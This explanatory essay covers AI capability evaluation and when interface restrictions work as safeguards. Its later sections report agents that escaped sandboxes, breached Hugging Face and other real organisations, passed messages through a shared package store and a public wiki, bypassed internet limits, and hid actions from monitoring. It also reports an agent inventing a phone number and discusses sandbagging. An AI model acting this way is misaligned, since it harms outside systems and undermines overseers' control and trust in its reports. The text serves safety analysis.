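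The records of failed runs can show whether a model lacked a skill or something else got in its way. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or that required something its agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also counted runs as failures if the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes gave a time horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes.

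Both figures lie well within the original estimate's uncertainty range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also warns that reading only the failed runs biases the result, presumably because nobody then removes the tasks with spurious successes.

A model can also fail a task because it refuses to do it. If an attacker might persuade it to comply, or run the weights without safeguards, the evaluator needs to know what it can do when it doesn't refuse. She can ask the developer for a version from before the safety training, or one with extra training to stop it refusing. She should also test that version on harmless tasks, in case the change has made it less capable.

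Filters outside the model complicate the evaluation. In tests of twelve commercial models, Jin and colleagues separated the models' own refusals from exchanges that the surrounding service silently dropped. The service's share reached 78.6 per cent in the most extreme case. An evaluator who credited this protection to the model would overestimate how safe the same weights would be without that service.

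Failures are hardest to interpret when a model may be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research showing that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may change their behaviour. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning and compared the model's scores with earlier trends and other benchmarks. It found no evidence of sandbagging but described its own evidence as weak.

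METR's conclusion also rested on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR hadn't independently verified these assurances. If a model might be holding back, the $e$ in the formula is lower and a failure is weaker evidence, but a success is just as conclusive.

### How large is the elicitation gap?

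The elicitation gap depends on how good the first attempt was, so no single figure can describe it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an often-quoted example. The 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple scaffold, and 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold.

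Pimpale and colleagues deliberately kept their scaffold simple. It stopped after 50 messages, and its prompts contained no advice specific to the benchmark, whereas the best scaffolds typically use more computation and often have separate prompts for finding a fault, writing tests and trying again. Part of the 29-point difference therefore comes from human knowledge about this kind of task, which a thief could also supply if he had it.

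Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 54 per cent with weak elicitation and 87 per cent with strong elicitation. For Cybench, the forecasts were 55 and 66 per cent. They think the gap on Cybench was smaller because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for it. A small gap may therefore mean either that better scaffolds would add little or that few people have tried to build them.

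An older survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), expressed such gaps as the extra training computation needed for the same increase in performance. If a model trained with computation $C$ does as well with an improvement as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with about twenty times as much computation. Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. These figures come from other researchers' results on models that are now very old, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in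 any one of them. But the difference in cost still matters, because many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measure a different gap, between the models that papers test and the best model publicly available at the time. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For the 12,668 papers with enough data, the median shortfall was 10.45 points on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

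The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates, so the researchers had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave the date and tested a model scored on the index, the median shortfall was only 3.52 points. The audit can't show whether a better model would have changed any paper's conclusion. It does show that a reader who sees a claim that AI fails at a task should check which model was tested before asking about its scaffold.

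### Twelve per cent against a threshold of forty

Suppose a company will add safeguards if its model can complete 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 12 per cent. A better scaffold would have to add 28 percentage points to reach the threshold.

The company could look at gaps from other benchmarks to judge whether that is likely, but it would have to decide how to apply them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement from 33 to 62.2 per cent is a gain of 29.2 points. It is also an increase by a factor of 1.9, and an increase in the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by a factor of 3.3. The table applies three gaps to the invented model in each of these ways:

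| Gap taken from | Add the same points | Multiply the score | Multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam (56.8 to 64.7) | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| Better scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified (33 to 62.2) | 41% | 23% | 31% |
| Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench (42 to 78) | 48% | 22% | 40% |

The gap from Humanity's Last Exam leaves the model far below the threshold by any method. For the other two gaps, whether the model reaches the threshold depends on the method. Adding points or multiplying the score can produce scores above 100 per cent. Multiplying the odds avoids this, but there is no good evidence that a change in odds on one benchmark carries over to another.

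A better approach is to measure the gap for this model on tasks of this kind. The company could pick a random quarter of the hacking tasks and spend several weeks on elicitation for them. If the score on those tasks rises from 12 to 18 per cent, the model is probably still some way below the threshold. If it rises to 35 per cent, the company would be unwise to rely on the remaining 5-point margin. The company also needs to know which interface the people who set the threshold had in mind, because 40 per cent in a single call could be much more worrying than 40 per cent after fifty attempts.

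### Allowing for improvements after the test

Some of the gap will appear only later, when people invent better methods. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin below the level of capability thought to be dangerous. The size of the buffer has to be based on a forecast.

METR made such a forecast for OpenAI's models. It used the models' past rate of improvement, repeatedly resampled its data to allow for uncertainty, and moved the starting point 60 days back in case OpenAI had similar models internally before release. It took a value near the top of the resulting range, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either of its threat models. The forecast assumed that no breakthrough would speed up the trend.

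In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The forecast was about OpenAI, so this doesn't refute it. But a margin based on one company's trend may not cover another's, and a margin is of little use once models reach the limit of what the test can measure.

### Fifty attempts at five per cent

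A model that usually fails can still be dangerous to someone with patience. Suppose it finds a working exploit in 5 per cent of attempts, which is again an invented figure, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

With only four attempts, the chance is about 19 per cent. The 5 per cent figure applies to a system that allows one attempt, so the limit on calls is part of the interface.

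If 5 per cent is the average success rate over many targets, fifty independent attempts at each would be expected to solve at most 92 per cent of them. Suppose half the targets are impossible for the model and it succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts at the others. The average is still 5 per cent, but fifty attempts at each target would solve only about half of them. If the model always succeeds on 5 per cent of targets and never on the rest, repeated attempts would still solve only 5 per cent.

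Real results seem to lie between these extremes. According to METR, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Repetition helps on the tasks in this last group. An evaluator should therefore publish the success rate for each task as well as the average.

The attempts also cost money. If each attempt cost $10, fifty would cost $500, and the average cost per success would be $10 divided by 0.05, or $200. Irregular, a security company that worked with the AI Security Institute on its experiment, proposes using this cost per success to judge whether an attack is worth an attacker's money. As an evaluator raises the token limit, the cost per success can fall at first because more runs succeed, then rise because runs that will fail anyway go on for longer.

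### Tests in the real world

The asymmetry between success and failure makes very small experiments worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for long, realistic tasks with few runs, in which people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. The researchers then read the records closely instead of calculating an average score.

For their first experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6, in the OpenClaw scaffold, to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The model had a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

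The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had reached a decision. These checks cost $35 an hour until the agent, unprompted, handed them to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. A benchmark that stopped the run at $100 would have recorded a failure, even though the agent had already finished nearly all the work.

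People stepped in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute only one of these interventions to the agent, which couldn't find login details they had given it. According to the records, it also made up a phone number for Apple's form. The sound switch in the finished app did nothing. So the experiment shows that the system could get an app through Apple's review, but not that it did the job honestly or well.

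A larger experiment at Anthropic, in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer), cost about $20,000. Repeating a test hundreds of times is impractical at that price, and a single run can't establish how reliable an agent is or which of two models is better. Open-world evaluations are most useful as a check on negative results. If a benchmark suggests that agents can't do something and one then does it for $25, evaluators should re-examine the benchmark's limits.

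### What the European code asks for

Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which the company expects people to use the model.

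Examples of such methods include more computation, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The Code thus asks for tests of the model in systems that resemble its likely uses and misuses. A bare question-and-answer test would hardly be enough for a model sold as a coding agent. But the wording is less clear about an unexpected scaffold that a well-meaning customer builds six months later, because this is neither a misuse nor a use the company foresaw.

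The Code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Such access helps evaluators distinguish what the weights can do from what the finished product allows.

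The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters had about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company may ignore the Code and show in another way that it complies with the Act, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for access to a model and recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

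Applying the Code's requirements still takes a good deal of judgement. METR's (2025) example of a company safety framework, which draws mainly on the Code, calls for "appropriate safety margins" but leaves the company to decide how large they should be. The Future of Life Institute lists some practices that companies already report, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores for the best of five attempts in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Both improve on a single attempt with a fixed limit, but a determined attacker would make far more than five attempts.

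Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. METR couldn't have discovered an omission from its own test results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

### What a report should state about the interface

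Readers often can't tell what an evaluator tested. Only 18.4 per cent of the full-text papers that Gringras and Salahshoor checked gave the date of the evaluation. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2 per cent stated whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items, called VERSIO-AI. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators record every human intervention, report costs and publish the logs, and the AI Security Institute asks for all limits on tokens, steps, time and money. For a reader who wants to know how far a result applies to another scaffold, a report should state:

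1. the exact version of the model, the date, the reasoning setting, and which refusals and filters were active;
2. what entered the input, including instructions, documents, descriptions of tools and any feedback on earlier answers;
3. what persisted between calls, and how the software shortened a long history;
4. what the output could do, and whether the tools were real or simulated;
5. who chose the next input, and when and why a person stepped in;
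6. how many attempts the model had at each task, with its scores at several token limits and the cost;
7. which other scaffolds the evaluator tried, how they scored, and which tasks she used to adjust them;
8. how large a margin she added, and which later changes would call for a new test.

If the report on the invented model gave only "12 per cent on hacking tasks", its developer couldn't judge how the model might do in other setups. Suppose the report instead gave 12 per cent for one attempt in the best of three scaffolds, without refusals, and showed that the score did not improve between 20 and 50 million tokens. The developer could then see that a higher token limit probably wouldn't raise the score to 40 per cent, but that nobody had yet checked what would happen if a customer made fifty attempts.

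## When can a restriction be relied on as a safeguard?

Suppose the owner of the web shop learns that the model behind her chatbot is good at finding ways into payment systems. The company that supplies the chatbot may tell her not to worry, because the interface doesn't let the model break into anything. That reply is sound if four conditions hold:

1. The harm needs the feature that the interface leaves out.
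2. The restriction works as its designers specified.
3. Users can't restore the feature.
4. The developer will test the system again before changing the restriction.

Without tools, a chatbot can't break into a payment system by itself, but it can still tell a thief where the vulnerability is, and he can do the rest himself. An evaluator therefore has to go through the threat model and mark the steps for which the chatbot would need the missing feature. If the attacker can do those steps himself, the restriction only slows him down.

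All four conditions have to hold together, so their chances of failing add up. If condition $i$ fails with probability $f_i$, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one fails})\le f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4$$

With invented values of 2, 5, 1 and 10 per cent, the reply could be unsound with a probability of up to 18 per cent. Making the software twice as reliable would take only 2.5 points off that total, while a firm commitment to retest could take off most of the 10. (If a condition fails, harm doesn't have to follow, but the interface no longer rules it out.)

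### Three ways to release a model

Three of the four conditions depend heavily on how a company releases its model. The exception is whether a harm needs the missing feature, which depends on the harm rather than the release.

With a chat product, the company runs the scaffold. It can leave out tools and saved notes, and its engineers can read the code to confirm that both are missing. Users can still paste in old answers and carry out the model's advice, but only by hand, at human speed. A determined user could write software to operate the chat window, although the company can look for accounts used this way and close them.

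Some chat products also let a customer's administrator switch features off, but these switches sometimes fail. IsDown's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI notice about a fault that lasted about 21 hours in business and education workspaces. Features including search, agents and memory were "missing, unavailable, or unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off". A school that had turned memory off could have had it on for most of a day. An administrator who relies on such a switch should therefore test the product as well as check the settings page.

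A company that offers programmatic access to a model can't rely on the absence of memory or tools as a safeguard, because customers send requests from their own software and build the scaffold themselves. Even if the company offers no tools, a customer can ask the model to write commands as ordinary text and have a program as short as Mini-SWE-Agent run them. OpenAI offers developers retained reasoning and compaction as settings, so adding those takes no programming. The company still controls its filters, the number of calls and who has an account, so it can rely on those restrictions.

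Customers who build their own scaffold may also lose protection that the company's product provides. OpenAI measured how often its models would compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. A safety result for ChatGPT therefore can't replace a test of the same model in other software.

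Once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody with suitable hardware can run them in any scaffold or train them further. Nobody has to use the simple chat program that the developer may have supplied. The model may also already have the skills needed to use tools. OpenAI's system card for its gpt-oss models, whose weights are free to download, describes how the company trained them to use tools. A developer can't take the weights back if a later scaffold turns out to be dangerous, so it has to do its strongest tests before publication.

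| Condition | Chat product | Programmatic access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction works as specified | The company can inspect and test the whole product | The company can test its own service, but not its customers' software | The developer no longer controls any part of the interface |
| Users can't restore the feature | Mostly true of automatic action; false of memory, which users can supply by pasting | False of tools, memory and repeated calls; true of limits on the account | False of everything, including refusals trained into the weights |
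| A new test comes before a change | The company can promise this | The company can promise it for the model, but customers change their scaffolds freely | Nobody can promise it for all users |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

It is hard to judge in advance whether a restriction will work as specified. Several failures in 2026 provide unusually detailed evidence that restrictions can fail. All of them involved agents with tools, so they don't show that a bare model would act.

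In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security faults. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full capability. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were meant to be separate from the public internet and OpenAI's own systems. They had tools such as a command line and could fetch software packages from an internal store.

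According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found a previously unknown flaw in that store and reached the public internet from 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details exposed online and faults in Hugging Face's systems to get into parts of its production infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

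Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents while investigating an alert about its internal systems. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation, removed the package store from the research environment and at first denied the agents all outgoing network access. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

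The isolation had already failed in the spring. In early May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to get out through the package store. A few days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages there. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time.

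In late June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the store, which went down on 4 July. Over the next two days, engineers fixed the faults they knew about, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

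The repairs in early July closed particular routes, but the evaluation was safe only if no route existed. The message board also served as memory, since one agent could use what another had learned even though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But rare events matter when a company runs many agents. If an agent finds a way out in one run in ten thousand, the chance that at least one does so in ten thousand independent runs is about 63 per cent. Runs are no longer independent once agents can leave messages for each other, because one agent's discovery can help the others.

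The technical report concludes that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust, and recommends several that don't depend on one another. The independence matters as much as the number. Suppose two barriers fail with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, but a shared component can defeat both at once with probability $c$. The chance that an agent gets through is

$$c+(1-c)\,q_1q_2$$

If two barriers each fail once in a hundred times and share no components, the chance that both fail together is 1 in 10,000. If they also share a component that fails once in 500 times and disables both, the chance rises to about 21 in 10,000. The package store was a shared component, because many separate sandboxes used it with the same login details.

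### Failures at outside testers and elsewhere

In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents at organisations that tested its models. One was at Irregular, a security company that had set up hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. One fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and operated it using login details it found. Irregular paused the evaluations, notified those affected and added safeguards to the environment.

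No model had to defeat a barrier in this case, because there was none. The false statement about the internet may also have made things worse. A model can avoid attacking real websites only if it can tell which ones are real, and the evaluators had given it a reason to think that none were.

The other incident was at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The Institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. In one, Sol registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another agent had left exposed. The Institute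 stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

An instruction of this kind is a weaker safeguard than a restriction on the interface, because it depends on how reliably the model follows it and on whether the evaluator anticipated every case. The Institute considers the missing explanation a possible cause.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Irregular reported related incidents with other companies' models in the environment where OpenAI's model attacked the website, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) lists Google and Anthropic among the firms affected by such cases.

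Even read-only access can turn out to allow more than intended. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of messages on a public wiki, although their internet access was nominally read-only. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company didn't disclose this for weeks. Outsiders can hardly judge how reliable a restriction is if they don't learn of its failures.

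### A missing tool and a blocked one

A restriction is much harder for a model to defeat if it leaves a tool out than if it blocks what the tool can reach. An agent with a command line in a sandbox can try different commands until one gets past the software that restricts it. A bare model can also write commands, but they have no effect if no program runs them.

People can still defeat a restriction by accident. A mistake like the one at Irregular, or a settings fault like the one in OpenAI's business workspaces, can give a model access that its operator believes it lacks. Even plain text passes through other software on its way to a reader. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the company's new isolation rules to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. An operator who wants to rely on a model's lack of a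 tool should check every program that handles the model's text.

A blocked tool also needs a new test whenever the model changes, even if the block doesn't. A block or sandbox may have held only because earlier models made little effort to get past it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a newer model, trained for long tasks, "often kept trying". The newer model also failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and restored limited access.

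### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In September 2026, as a safeguard, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools. It did so because of a training run on 20 September in which an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that a service for looking up internet addresses could still connect to the internet, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot.

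OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe enough, had assumed that "the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's explanation quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Monitoring detected the bypass in under 15 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The training already penalised this behaviour correctly, but that hadn't prevented it either.

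OpenAI abandoned the training of that model. For its most capable models, it also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a model after training. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. Either way, the wording does not cover calls in which a model only answers a question. It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI used the models that way during the pause. In its October announcement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the company says only that it paused frontier training and later resumed training and inference.

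This was broader than OpenAI's first response to the July break-in, when it paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided for each kind of work whether that work could resume. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

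During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the tests found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out routes that are hard to use or visible to its monitoring, and a visible route is safe only if somebody stops the run in time.

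OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The agents got their browsers and coding environments back, but without a connection to the live internet. They now work with a large collection of stored web pages and simulated applications, and can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI replaced a ban on tools with a limit on what the tools can reach. The safety cases it uses to decide whether further training can go ahead must now also include extensive attempts to break its own defences.

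A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, gives reason not to treat the matter as settled. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

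The limit also applies only to research and training. According to Radar Digital, it doesn't affect the internet access of products that OpenAI has already launched. A model may therefore be trained with access only to stored pages, then given access to the live web when customers use it. Good behaviour offline can't show how the model will behave once its actions reach other people's computers, so a developer needs another test before giving it live access.

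### What a restriction costs

Restrictions can be expensive and delay research. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and a significant number of projects involving its Astra model were still waiting in August. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation used to run the monitored models. A team with a fixed computing budget could therefore do about a sixth less work, because 20 of every 120 units of computation would go to monitoring.

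Isolation is also complicated to maintain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that training needs many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Each change could open an unintended gap. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone.

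Adler's objection applies best to complete disconnection. OpenAI kept the connections that its staff need to run and monitor experiments, and tried to prevent the models from using them. This is much less burdensome, but because the connections still exist, the restriction needs constant testing. According to InfoCom, Anthropic had also begun to limit its newest models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

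Drawbacks like these create pressure to relax a restriction, on top of the commercial pressure to build agents. The pressure is strongest when nothing has gone wrong for a while, because people see the delays but not the accidents the restriction prevented. It helps to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a change. OpenAI did this in September when it made ending the pause conditional on confirmation of the repair and on further attempts to break the system. If a company sets such a condition only after a project has fallen behind, it will be tempted to choose one the project already meets.

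A restriction can also do less visible harm by giving people false confidence. They may become less careful about the model's propensities and slower to act on an alert, and if the restriction then fails, the damage is greater than if they had never relied on it. The staff who let ExploitGym continue in June knew that agents were using the package store in ways nobody had planned. They might have reacted differently if they had thought the sandbox would probably leak.

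A restriction that holds removes whole routes to harm, whatever the model's aims are. An agent with no path to a payment system can't charge anybody's card, by mistake or on purpose. Restrictions also make testing easier. Five features that can each be on or off give $2^5=32$ combinations, and removing three of the features leaves four, few enough for an evaluator to test each one many times.

A restriction best balances safety and usefulness when it removes something the work doesn't need. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't require the live internet. If so, an offline copy of the web preserves most of the value and closes many routes to other people's systems. The shop owner would lose most of what makes her coding agent useful if she stopped it from running code. She could instead let it run code on a copy of the shop, with invented customers and no connection to the real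 payment system, and review each repair before installing it. She would still have to check that the copy is disconnected, both from time to time and whenever she changes the model.
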